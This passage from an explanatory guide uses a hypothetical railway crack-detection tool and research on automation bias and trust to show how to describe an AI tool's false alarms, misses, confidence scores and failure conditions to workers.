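Two tools can have the same overall error rate but make very different errors. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*. They had 70 people from a Canadian university search sonar images of the seabed for mines, using a simulated detection system that drew a box around anything it classified as a mine. Each participant searched 100 images at each of two system settings, and half of each set contained a mine.

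| Setting | False alarms | Misses | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | 11 | 17 |
| High | 12 | 5 | 17 |

The statement "the system is 83% accurate" would be true at both settings, although the low setting misses more than twice as many mines. Half the participants were told which setting was in use, what false-alarm rate to expect, and whether the system might find more or fewer mines as a result, while the other half were told none of this.

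Participants who had this information trusted the system more. It also kept their decisions about the same at both settings, whereas those without it reported mines more readily when the system raised more alarms, even though the number of mines had not changed. But the information did not make them significantly better at telling mines from harmless objects. On average, participants were right about 81% of images at the low setting and 82% at the high one, compared with 84% in a later round without the system. Most were students with no experience of reading sonar, so trained operators might make better use of the information.

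The script also shows how easily such a figure can mislead. At the high setting, participants were told to expect a false alarm on 24% of the trials, but there were 12 false alarms in 100 trials. The 24% was the share of the 50 images without a mine that the system wrongly flagged. If trained researchers can confuse these two rates, a railway manager writing a notice could too.

False alarms and misses also call for different actions. In aviation experiments, researchers often measure operators' responses to an alert separately from their responses when there is no alert (Li, 2025, *Effect of Reliability Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*). If the railway gives track inspectors only the false-alarm figure, they have no reason to look at anything the tool passes.

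But a false-alarm rate alone does not show what share of alarms are right (the positive predictive value). At the high setting in the mine experiment, 45 of the 57 alarms (79%) were right, because half the images contained a mine. If only one image in 100 had contained a mine, the same 24% false-alarm rate would have meant that fewer than 4% of the alarms were right. Knocton and colleagues suggest that future studies test the positive predictive value instead, since operators appear to be sensitive to it.

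This sensitivity could also cause harm. Knocton and colleagues cite research on the "cry-wolf" effect, in which people begin to ignore alerts, including correct ones, after too many false alarms. An inspector who reads that only 15% of flags are right could dismiss them too quickly and miss some of the 90 real cracks. The railway should therefore explain that flags are still worth checking because about one in six or seven flagged images shows a crack, compared with one in 100 of all images.

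### Percentages, counts and analogies

The railway could describe the same tool in several ways.

| Format | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | "The tool can make mistakes." | Does not say how often, or of which kind |
| Overall accuracy | "The tool is right about 95% of images." | Is the same on a line where under 2% of flags are right |
| Separate percentages | "It misses 10% of cracks and wrongly flags 5% of sound rails." | Does not show how many flags are right unless the inspector also knows how common cracks are |
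| Counts | "Of 585 flags, 90 are real. Of 100 cracks, the tool misses 10." | Holds only for a line with the same share of cracks, at the same threshold |

Psychologists call counts like those in the last row natural frequencies. They come from following one group of cases, here the 10,000 images, and counting the outcomes. Because the counts already reflect how rare cracks are, an inspector can see that 90 of 585 flags are real without using the formula for positive predictive value. In the 1990s, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage found that people answered such questions correctly more often with natural frequencies than with percentages.

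Writing "5 in 100" instead of "5%" does not have the same advantage. An inspector who reads "The tool wrongly flags 5 in 100 sound rails" must still work out how many sound rails there are for each cracked one. Hunsicker and colleagues gave percentages and also explained that 85% accuracy meant 85 correct predictions in 100 cases. Every participant saw both forms, so the study cannot show whether the counts helped.

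Someone who understands the figure may still use it poorly. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) used analogies to familiar things to explain a system's accuracy in experiments where people predicted whether applicants would repay a loan. The analogies did not help people follow the system when it was right and rely on themselves when it was wrong. The researchers suspected that people overestimated their own ability at the task, which a clearer account of the system's accuracy would not correct.

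The way a tool displays a single score may also matter less than designers hope. In *A Balancing Act*, Echeverry tested displays modelled on the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps child-protection hotline staff in Pennsylvania decide which reports to investigate. The 225 participants read about one case that the tool had scored 57.5 out of 100 for risk, and rated the risk as low, medium or high. Some saw the score on a dial and others as an array of small icons, with either a percentage or a verbal label.

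The average rating was almost the same in all four groups. People who saw a percentage found the tool slightly more useful (4.2 out of 5, compared with 3.8 or 3.9 for those who saw a label), but this was the only one of several questions on which the groups differed significantly. The study is an unpublished draft, and Echeverry warns that some participants may have lied about having a background in social work to get the $5 reward.

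All the participants read that the tool's error rate was 5.5%, so the experiment cannot show what effect stating an error rate has. The stated rate was unhelpful, though. The text described it as the percentage of times that the tool makes an incorrect prediction, but a score of 57.5 is neither right nor wrong until someone decides which scores count as a prediction of harm. The figure also combined children at risk whom the tool missed with families it wrongly marked as dangerous, and a call screener would want a separate rate for each. One participant rated the case high risk because the score was "more than half", which suggests that people may read a risk score as a yes-or-no answer.

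If an employer is unsure of its figures and gives a strong warning as a precaution, this can also backfire. Vicente and Matute cite a study by Gaba and colleagues in which people were less likely to trust a fair model after reading a warning that it was biased. If the railway exaggerated the tool's errors, inspectors could start rejecting correct flags.

### Two notices for the track inspectors

Suppose the railway's trial on its own line produced the figures used so far, including the poor result in tunnels. It could put up this notice:

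> Our new AI inspection system is 95% accurate. Like any system, it can occasionally make mistakes, so please use your professional judgement at all times.

The notice's first sentence is true, but overall accuracy means little when cracks are rare. The word "occasionally" misleads the person who opens the flags, because most flags are false alarms. The notice also leaves out that the tool misses cracks, mostly in tunnels. "Use your professional judgement" does not tell inspectors to do anything differently.

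A better notice would be:

> In every 10,000 images of this line, about 100 show a crack. The tool flags about 585 images, including about 90 of those 100. The other 495 are false alarms. Open every flagged image and look at the rail itself before you decide. The tool misses about 10 cracks. It misses 2 of the 80 on open track and 8 of the 20 in tunnels, so check every tunnel image, including those that the tool passes. These figures come from our trial on this line with the present cameras and threshold. The trial included only 20 cracks in tunnels, so the tunnel figure is uncertain. We will send you new figures if we change the cameras, the software or the threshold. If you find a crack that the tool passed, please report it to the track data team.

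This notice gives false alarms and misses separately, as counts that inspectors can compare with what they see. It also states where the tool is weakest and what to do there, which no message in Vicente and Matute's experiments did. Eight of the ten missed cracks are in tunnels, but an inspector told only that the tool misses one crack in ten might spread any extra effort over the whole line.

Telling inspectors to check every tunnel image works only if the railway gives them time to do it. If the railway cannot, it should drop the instruction and find another way to inspect the tunnels, rather than leave inspectors with a rule they cannot follow.

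The better notice is also much longer, so people may forget most of it. Vicente and Matute chose their general warning partly because they thought a simpler message would be easier to remember. The railway could use the full notice in training and show one line on the screen at the start of each shift, such as "About 2 flags in 13 are real. Check all tunnel images."

None of the experiments above tested a notice like this, so the railway should try it before relying on it. It could give each notice to half the inspectors, chosen at random, then show all of them the same images, including some cracks that the tool flagged and some that it missed. The railway would count how many cracks of each kind each group found and how many sound rails each group sent crews to. A questionnaire about trust would not be enough, because Knocton and colleagues' participants trusted the system more after hearing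 its false-alarm rate but were no better at finding mines.

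## Signalling doubt about a single output

An inspector who knows only that about 2 flags in 13 are real overall does not know which flags to doubt. To signal doubt about a particular output, the tool can display a confidence score, list several possible answers, or give no answer and pass the image to the inspector. The railway can also describe the conditions in which the tool often fails, such as wet rails or night images.

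### How a confidence score arises

Most image classifiers first calculate a raw number for each possible answer, which is higher the more the image resembles the training examples of that answer. A formula called softmax then turns the raw numbers into shares that add up to 100%:

Confidence in "cracked" = e^(raw number for cracked) ÷ [e^(raw number for cracked) + e^(raw number for sound)]

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. If the raw number is 2 for "cracked" and 0 for "sound", the confidence in "cracked" is 7.39 ÷ (7.39 + 1), or 88%. The result looks like a probability, but the formula does not compare it with what repair crews find.

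The railway can check whether the scores are calibrated by grouping the flags by confidence and counting how many in each group were real cracks. In this made-up table for the 585 flags, the score is the tool's estimate of the probability that the flagged rail is cracked.

| Average confidence | Flags | Real cracks | Share that were real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 32 | 80% | 10 points |
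| 60% | 45 | 18 | 40% | 20 points |
| 20% | 500 | 40 | 8% | 12 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, with each group counted according to its size:

Expected calibration error = sum over all groups of (outputs in the group ÷ all outputs) × |share that were right − average confidence|

For this table it is (40 × 10 + 45 × 20 + 500 × 12) ÷ 585, or about 12 percentage points. The scores are too high in all three groups, but they still help the inspector, because a flag with 90% confidence is ten times as likely to be real as one with 20%.

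A low calibration error does not make a score useful. If the tool gave every flag a confidence of 15%, its calibration error would be almost zero, since about 15% of all flags are real. But the scores would not help the inspector decide which flags to look at first.

Calibration can also fail when the tool moves to a different line. Suppose the supplier calibrated the scores on test images, half of which showed a crack. In that test, 80% confidence meant four cracked rails for every sound one. On a line where sound rails are 99 times as common as cracked ones, the same score means four cracked rails for every 99 sound ones, or about a 4% chance of a crack. The supplier can correct for this if it knows how common cracks are on the line.

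### Whether people act on the scores

Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, tested confidence scores shown alongside a stated accuracy. They asked 1,224 people online to predict whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. Participants first read that a model was right either 60% or 90% of the time. In each case, they made a prediction, saw the model's prediction and confidence score, and then made a final choice. After 20 cases, they learned that the model had been right on 55% or 95% of them.

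Some participants saw only confidence scores between 0.5 and 0.8, and others only scores between 0.8 and 1. The higher scores made people think the predictions were more likely to be right, but did not reliably make them follow the predictions more often. The stated accuracy did affect their choices. For example, among people whose model was right on 55% of the first 20 cases, those told it was 90% accurate switched to its answer 5.5 percentage points more often than those told it was 60% accurate. Once people learned how the model had done on the first 20 cases, that result influenced their choices more than the stated accuracy or the confidence scores.

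Each participant saw only high scores or only low ones, so the experiment did not test whether workers would ignore a score that varied widely from case to case. The scores also carried little information. On the 40 cases, only one of the four models had a statistically significant correlation between its confidence and whether it was right.

Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023), in *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, used scores that did vary widely. Their 201 participants chose from six labels to identify the plant or animal in each of 32 photographs, before and after seeing an AI's ranked suggestions. About half also saw the probability of each label, as a number and a coloured bar. Participants were right 36% of the time before seeing the suggestions. Afterwards, those who saw the probabilities were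 right 57% of the time, compared with 52% for those who saw only the ranking.

However, someone who always chose the AI's top suggestion would have been right 59% of the time. The probabilities may have helped by making people follow the AI more, rather than by helping them find its errors. The averages don't show which explanation is right, because they combine images the AI got right with images it got wrong.

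### Pharmacists checking pills

A randomised trial with 30 American pharmacists comes closer to real work. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) asked each pharmacist to compare photographs of filled medicine bottles with reference images and accept or reject the contents. Each checked 100 bottles with an AI and 100 without. For half the pharmacists, the AI showed whether the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score line matched. The other half also saw a chart of the AI's confidence.

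To make the chart, the researchers ran the AI 50 times on each photograph with random parts of its network switched off. The chart showed a green peak if the 50 results agreed on a high probability, and a flat, multicoloured spread if they disagreed.

The AI normally identifies 98.46% of pills correctly, but the researchers selected cases to lower this to 79% so that pharmacists would see enough errors. The table shows how often pharmacists made the correct decision. Pharmacists working without the AI received no recommendation, so their figures cover all wrong drugs or all right drugs.

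| AI's recommendation | Cases per pharmacist | Without AI | AI without chart | AI with chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject a wrong drug (helpful) | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Accept the right drug (helpful) | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Accept a wrong drug (unhelpful) | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Reject the right drug (unhelpful) | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

The most dangerous of these recommendations is to accept a wrong drug. Lester and colleagues conclude that the chart protected pharmacists against it, but each pharmacist saw only two such cases. The percentages amount to 25 correct decisions out of 30 with the chart and 23 out of 30 without it, a difference too small to support that conclusion.

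The chart also seems to have made pharmacists more cautious when the AI was right. They rejected about 6% of the correct drugs that the AI had told them to accept, compared with under 1% without the chart. Correct drugs that the AI accepts would be by far the most common cases in a real pharmacy. If pharmacists behaved the same way there, they would needlessly reject about 59 of every 1,000 such drugs with the chart and 8 without it. Over the whole experiment, pharmacists were right 93.1% of the time with the AI and the chart, 94.2% with the AI but no chart, and 91.3% without the AI.

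Lester and colleagues consider unnecessary checks acceptable to keep the wrong medicine from patients. That would be reasonable if the chart prevented such errors, but a pharmacy would need a larger trial to find out whether it does.

Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, tracked the same pharmacists' eyes through their webcams. Those with the chart looked at the photograph of the filled bottle for a median of 0.92 seconds, compared with 0.80 seconds for those without it. Pharmacists looked at this photograph for 1.30 seconds when the AI's recommendation was wrong and 0.81 seconds when it was right, so they often seem to have noticed that something needed a closer look.

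Pharmacists with the chart looked at the photograph for longer but decided faster. When the AI approved a wrong drug, for example, they took 5.8 seconds, compared with 7.7 for the other group. But the chart may not be the reason, since each group had only 15 people and those with the chart were about seven years younger on average.

### Numbers and traffic lights

An employer that wants to show a system's confidence in an output must also choose how to display it. *Investigating the Impact of Confidence Scores in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Daling and colleagues, 2025), a research plan from RWTH Aachen University in Germany, points out that a percentage is hard to interpret when there are many possible answers. If there are two answers, a score of 50% means they are equally likely, but if there are ten, it could mean that one is much more likely than any of the others.

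Coloured symbols are simpler, but someone has to decide where each colour begins, and it is easy to make mistakes. The plan's own example uses green for scores above 0.70, yellow for 0.50 to 0.79 and red for scores below 0.40. A score of 0.75 would be both green and yellow, and 0.45 would have no colour.

The Aachen researchers Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt then tested the two formats in a simulated customer-service job (*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, 2026). They had 104 people answer ten emails about Wi-Fi adapters by choosing from eight prepared replies. An AI ranked the replies and showed its confidence in each as either a decimal or a traffic light. Participants read that its first choice was right 80% of the time. For two of the emails, the AI ranked the right reply second.

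| Scores for the AI's wrong first choice and the right reply | Traffic lights | Right answers with decimals | Right answers with traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.24 | Yellow and red | 51 of 53 | 43 of 51 |
| 0.57 and 0.43 | Both yellow | 35 of 53 | 45 of 51 |

In the first case, the red light may have steered people away from the right reply. In the second, two yellow lights may have led them to compare both replies, while the decimals still favoured the wrong one. So neither format was better overall, and the traffic light's effect depended on where the colour boundaries fell.

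Results also differed significantly on a third email, and the researchers could not explain why. The paper is inconsistent about whether this email was one of the AI's errors. The 2025 plan included a group that saw no confidence display, but the 2026 experiment did not, so it cannot show whether either format was better than no display. Participants found the two formats about equally demanding.

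### Lists of possible answers

A tool can also show doubt by listing more than one answer. Suppose a more detailed crack-finding tool distinguishes between cracks, scratches and sound rails. It could list only "crack" for a clear image and "crack or scratch" for a doubtful one. Conformal prediction is a way to choose these lists so that they contain the right answer at a rate the railway sets in advance, such as 90%. It works as follows:

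1. The railway takes 99 images whose true answer it knows and which the supplier did not use in training.
2. For each image, it subtracts the tool's score for the true answer from 1. A large result means that the tool did badly on that image.
3. It sorts the 99 results from smallest to largest and takes the 90th. Suppose this is 0.7.
4. For each new image, the tool lists every answer with a score of at least 0.3, which is 1 minus 0.7.

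If the scores for a new image are 55% for a crack, 40% for a scratch and 5% for a sound rail, the list is "crack or scratch". If the score for a crack is 95%, the list is just "crack".

In general, for n test images and an accepted error rate α, the railway takes the result at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.9, or 90. The guarantee is:

Probability that the list contains the right answer ≥ 1 − α

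The guarantee holds even if the scores are badly calibrated, but only if the new images come from the same mix of conditions as the test images. If the railway changes the cameras, it has to repeat the procedure. An ordinary list of top suggestions has no such guarantee. In the plant and animal experiment, the AI's five suggestions did not include the right label for 5 of the 32 images.

The 90% is an average over many images, so it does not mean that the list for any one image has a 90% chance of being right. Lists may be right almost every time for clear images but much less often for tunnel images.

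The average is especially misleading when cracks are rare. A tool that listed only "sound" for every image would meet the 90% target without listing a single crack. To prevent this, the railway can calculate a separate cutoff from images of cracked rails alone, so that the lists include "crack" for at least 90% of cracked rails. This requires enough images of cracks, and the 20 tunnel cracks in the railway's trial would give only a rough cutoff for tunnels.

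Some evidence suggests that these lists help people. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which people were more accurate with conformal lists than with fixed-length lists that contained the right answer equally often. One difference is that the length of a conformal list shows how doubtful the case is.

### Giving no answer

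If the list for an image is "crack, scratch or sound", the inspector learns only that the tool cannot tell them apart. The tool could instead give no answer and pass the image to the inspector, which researchers call abstention or selective prediction. The railway chooses the confidence level below which the tool abstains. A higher level removes more wrong answers but gives inspectors more work. If the tool abstained on 5% of the 10,000 images, inspectors would have up to 500 images to judge in addition to the 585 flags.

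*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compared treatment decisions that 259 clinicians made without AI predictions, with all of them, and with some potentially harmful ones withheld. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives.

The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, and added some mistakes to make the selection more realistic. A real tool would not have these diagnoses, so it would probably withhold some correct predictions and show some wrong ones.

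One possible reason for the extra false negatives is that clinicians took the lack of a prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. Track inspectors could do the same, especially if an image with no prediction looks just like one the tool has passed. The screen should therefore display something like "Not assessed. Inspect this rail as you would without the tool."

### Wrong answers with high confidence

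Displayed scores, lists and abstention all rely on the tool's scores to reveal doubtful cases. They can fail if the tool gives a wrong answer a very high score, which is most likely when an image is unlike anything in its training examples. A tool with only two answers, "cracked" and "sound", has to divide 100% between them even if the image shows an unrelated object.

Harris, Capiola and colleagues explain in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria* that ordinary classifiers are designed on the assumption that training covers every kind of case, so they can give an unfamiliar object the same high confidence as a familiar one. Other models detect unfamiliar inputs and give them low confidence, and the researchers tested how people work with one of these models.

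In one experiment, 130 participants had 18 seconds to correct the labels on each set of 15 animal pictures. The model had learned to recognise only cats and dogs. One group saw errors in which it had mistaken cats and dogs for each other, while the other saw errors on animals it had not learned to recognise, such as squirrels. Each set contained five errors, all marked as low-confidence with a yellow border.

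People who saw the unfamiliar animals felt they better understood how the model worked, but they corrected slightly fewer errors (4.25 out of 5, compared with 4.57). They also responded a little faster, perhaps because they looked less carefully. Some participants checked only the yellow pictures, which worked because the model marked every error. If it had given a squirrel a green border, these people would probably have missed it.

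A related experiment, *Trustworthiness Perceptions of Machine Learning Algorithms*, did include a model that was highly confident whether or not it was right. The 130 participants did better with a calibrated model.

An inspector cannot tell from a high score that an image is unfamiliar to the tool, but may be able to tell by looking at the image. There might be snow on the rail, a leaf stuck to the lens or a type of joint the inspector has not seen on this line. The inspector may also know something the tool does not use, such as that a crew ground the rail yesterday. If two trains photographed the same rail an hour apart and only one image is flagged, the inspector has another reason to look more closely.

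This helps only with images that the inspector opens, so the railway needs a separate check that sends blurred, very dark or otherwise unusual images to an inspector, whatever the tool's score.

### Describing where the tool fails

The railway can also tell inspectors in plain words which conditions make the tool less reliable. It finds these conditions by grouping the errors from its trial by weather, time of day, type of rail and location, and looking for groups with unusually high error rates. A warning about night images, for example, does not depend on the tool's confidence score, so it still applies when the tool gives a wrong answer a high score.

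In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), Cabrera, Perer and Hong tested descriptions of how an AI performed on particular groups of cases. The 225 participants looked for fake reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. The descriptions could make people more accurate, both by helping them notice the AI's failures and by leading them to rely on it more where it did well. But Vered and colleagues found that such descriptions do not always stop people from following wrong advice.

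A description is more useful if it names something the worker can see and says what to do about it. "Performance may be reduced in adverse conditions" does neither. The railway could write this instead:

> On wet rails, the tool often mistakes reflections for cracks and can miss real cracks under water. If the rail in the image is wet, do not rely on the confidence score. Ask for another image to be taken when the rail is dry.

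The railway can give error figures only for the conditions it has tested. If its trial took place in summer, it should tell inspectors that it has no figures for snow. It should also keep the list of warnings short and, where possible, have the software show each one only when it applies, for example on every image taken after dark.

### Explanations of an output

Many tools also try to explain their outputs, for example with a heatmap that shows which parts of an image most affected the result. In principle, the heatmap can help an inspector notice when the tool has flagged a rail because of a shadow beside it.

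In practice, explanations have not helped much. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Explaining the AI's output made no significant difference to this, nor did showing its confidence. The meta-analysis measured overall performance, so explanations could still have helped people spot errors in some of the experiments.

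A randomised trial tested error detection more directly. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 American clinicians descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. Some of the AI predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which for the biased models could highlight parts of the X-ray unrelated to the disease.

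| AI predictions | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

These changes are relative to the clinicians' 73% accuracy without the AI. With the biased models, the heatmaps reduced the loss of accuracy by only about two points, which was not statistically significant. So most of the harm remained even when clinicians could see that the AI had used the wrong part of the image.

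Lester and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and colleagues which found that explanations can also make people rely on a tool too much. A heatmap shows only where the tool found its evidence. One centred on the rail may reassure an inspector, even though a scratch would produce much the same heatmap as a crack. If a railway uses heatmaps, it should teach inspectors that one centred on a shadow or a sleeper is a reason to doubt the flag, but that one centred on the rail does not confirm a crack.

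## What workers learn from the errors they see

A notice or a confidence score gives an inspector a first idea of how reliable the crack-finding tool is. The inspector then forms an opinion from using it every day. This can happen quickly. In Rechkemmer and Yin's dating experiment, the model's record over 20 cases influenced people more than the accuracy they had read about beforehand. But an inspector sees some of the tool's errors far more often than others, so experience can be misleading.

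### Five shifts on the line

With ten cracks among the 9,415 images that the tool passes, an inspector who checks 200 unflagged images a shift would come across a missed crack about once every five shifts on average, and about one inspector in eight would go ten shifts without coming across one. Inspectors may also overlook some of these cracks. If they recognised 70% of them, they would notice one about every seven shifts. They could notice them even less often, because a crack that the tool misses may also be hard for people to see.

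Suppose the same inspector also handles the flags from that stretch of track. Five shifts would look roughly like this:

| What the inspector meets | Number | How the inspector finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Sound rails that the tool passed | 999 | Usually no one confirms it |
| False alarms | 53 | The image shows a sound rail, or a crew finds nothing |
| Correct flags | 10 | A crew confirms the crack |
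| Missed cracks | 1 | Only by spotting it |

After a few weeks, checking unflagged images can seem pointless. An inspector who skips the checks saves time immediately and sees no bad result, because nobody reports the cracks that he or she did not look for. An inspector can also easily get into the habit of dismissing flags, because there is about a one in five chance that all the flags in a run of ten are false.

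Workers also need to learn how their decisions turned out. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes RisCanvi, a system that rates how likely prisoners in Catalonia are to reoffend. Only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk reoffend, yet officials disagree with its ratings 3.2% of the time. The system does not show officials the 18% figure, and they may wait years to learn whether a rating was right. The 3.2% covers low ratings as well as high ones, so it does not measure how often officials accept a wrong high-risk rating.

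### Looking less closely

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. They also looked at these cancers less often and for less time when they had the AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. This suggests that they missed many of the cancers because they did not look at them properly. Sánchez treats the result as an early sign because the study was small and deliberately included many AI errors.

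People may also search less well once the tool is gone. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who performed colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel). In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, they found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. This fits with Vicente and Matute's third experiment, in which people who had used the AI without a warning kept making the AI's errors after it was switched off. But the Polish study had no comparison group, so differences in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall.

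Workers can search less carefully without making the overall result worse. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, also described by Sánchez, breast screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with the usual two readers. Slightly fewer cancers were found between screening rounds with AI support (1.55 per 1,000, compared with 1.76). If the readers did become less careful, the AI's help more than made up for it. The same could be true at a railway, but the railway would need to know the combined error rate of the tool and inspector to tell.

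### When experts receive wrong advice

The best-known experiment on what workers learn from errors is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), in which Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

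| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong grade more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The ten correct suggestions may have made them trust the AI too much, but the experiment can't show this because no group saw errors from the start. The radiologists also did no readings without a suggestion, so it is unclear how many of the 12 difficult cases they would have graded correctly alone. Sánchez adds that real systems make far fewer errors than this one and that no patient depended on the answers.

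Experience protected people better in a later study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, in 20 brain scans, with and without AI. When the AI raised false alarms, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. With so few readers, this is weak evidence that experts are safe, and it covers only false alarms of this kind.

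In Rainey and colleagues' experiment with X-rays, students were also easier to sway than qualified radiographers. After seeing the AI's diagnosis, students said they had changed their minds in 33% of cases and radiographers in 19%. When the AI was wrong, the students' accuracy fell from 59% to 49%, while the radiographers' fell from 69% to 64%. When the AI was right, both groups' accuracy rose by 13 to 15 points.

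Trust in the AI fell in both groups by 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 5, after only three examinations each. Nobody told participants which diagnoses were wrong, so they had to judge the AI against their own reading of the X-rays. Without the AI, they were right only about half the time, so some of the "errors" that lowered their trust were probably their own. Some people left before the final trust question, and many took part on a phone, where X-rays are hard to read.

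*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025. In the trial, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored an average of 73% for their reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 76% of the time, compared with 91% for the others.

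About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Making the tool optional therefore did not prevent the harm. Doctors also defer to wrong advice from people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether it came from an AI or a human expert.

### Rejecting a tool after a visible mistake

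People can also become too suspicious of a tool. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to use it than people who had not, even when they had seen it outperform a human. The researchers called this algorithm aversion. People also tend to lose more trust in a tool than in a human adviser after the same mistake.

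The forecasting and mammography results seem to conflict because the participants had different information. In the forecasting experiments, people saw the model's forecast and then the true result, so its mistakes were obvious. The radiologists had no true result to compare with the suggestion. Railway inspectors can see the tool's false alarms but not most of its misses, so the same inspector could become too suspicious of its flags and too confident about the images it passes.

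Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, measured how much less people rely on an AI after seeing its errors. They showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five had failed. Participants could then bid for the chance to use the AI on a new diagram and win 50 cents if it succeeded.

| Failures in ten attempts | Average bid | Expected winnings at that failure rate |
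|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The last column shows the expected winnings, which are the 50-cent prize multiplied by the AI's success rate. Expected winnings fell by 20 cents between one failure and five, but bids fell by only 6 cents. People noticed the errors but greatly underreacted to them. The comparison is rough because success also depended on how well participants wrote their instructions to the AI.

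The researchers had expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on complicated ones. The average bids were 23 and 25 cents, and the difference was not statistically significant. But people who saw the AI fail on simple diagrams lowered their general opinion of AI's usefulness slightly more. An inspector might likewise speak badly of a tool that misses an obvious crack but keep using it as before. This would be reasonable if the tool were good at finding hairline cracks that people miss.

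### Early, late and serious errors

A tool could make its worst mistake on an inspector's first day or after it has worked well for a year. Earlier experiments with robots had mixed results on which harms trust more. Some found that late failures did, while one found that serious early failures did.

*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 364 people who imagined they were military operators or social media moderators. Each saw an AI classify 14 images. Some saw no errors, and others saw one false alarm, either minor or serious, at the beginning, at the end or at a random point. Everyone then rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5.

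Average trust was 3.11 after an error on the first image and 3.01 after one on the last, so timing alone made little difference between these two groups. Trust was lower after a serious error on the last image (2.72) than after a minor one (3.35). The differences between particular groups were statistically significant only among the "military operators". When the researchers left out the people who had seen no errors, the combined effect of severity and timing was no longer significant (p = 0.08).

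The participants gave their ratings straight after the last image, when a late error was still fresh. Some who saw an early error said they changed their minds as the AI classified everything after it correctly. A late error might also matter less after another week of good results. The experiment left out misses because people had reacted differently to them in an earlier test. It also did not measure whether anyone relied on the AI less.

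Lower trust may not change behaviour much. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies, only one of which deliberately exposed people to AI errors and measured their reliance afterwards. In that study, reliance fell less than trust. So if inspectors complain about the tool after a serious mistake, the railway should not assume that they now check it more carefully. The railway should tell them how common that mistake is and whether they need to do anything differently. "The tool has passed two cracks like this in the past year, both under standing water" is more useful than a general reminder to stay alert.

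### Practising on real failures

The railway can already train inspectors with images from its trial, in which the tool raised 495 false alarms and missed ten cracks. It can show inspectors some of these images with the tool's output, ask for a decision and then reveal what the crew found. In an hour, inspectors would see more missed cracks than in several weeks of work, and would learn what those cracks look like.

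There is some evidence that experiencing errors during training helps workers. In a 2008 laboratory experiment with 24 people, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey exposed some participants to failures of an automated aid during training. These participants later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly than those who had only heard that it could fail, although they still did not check everything.

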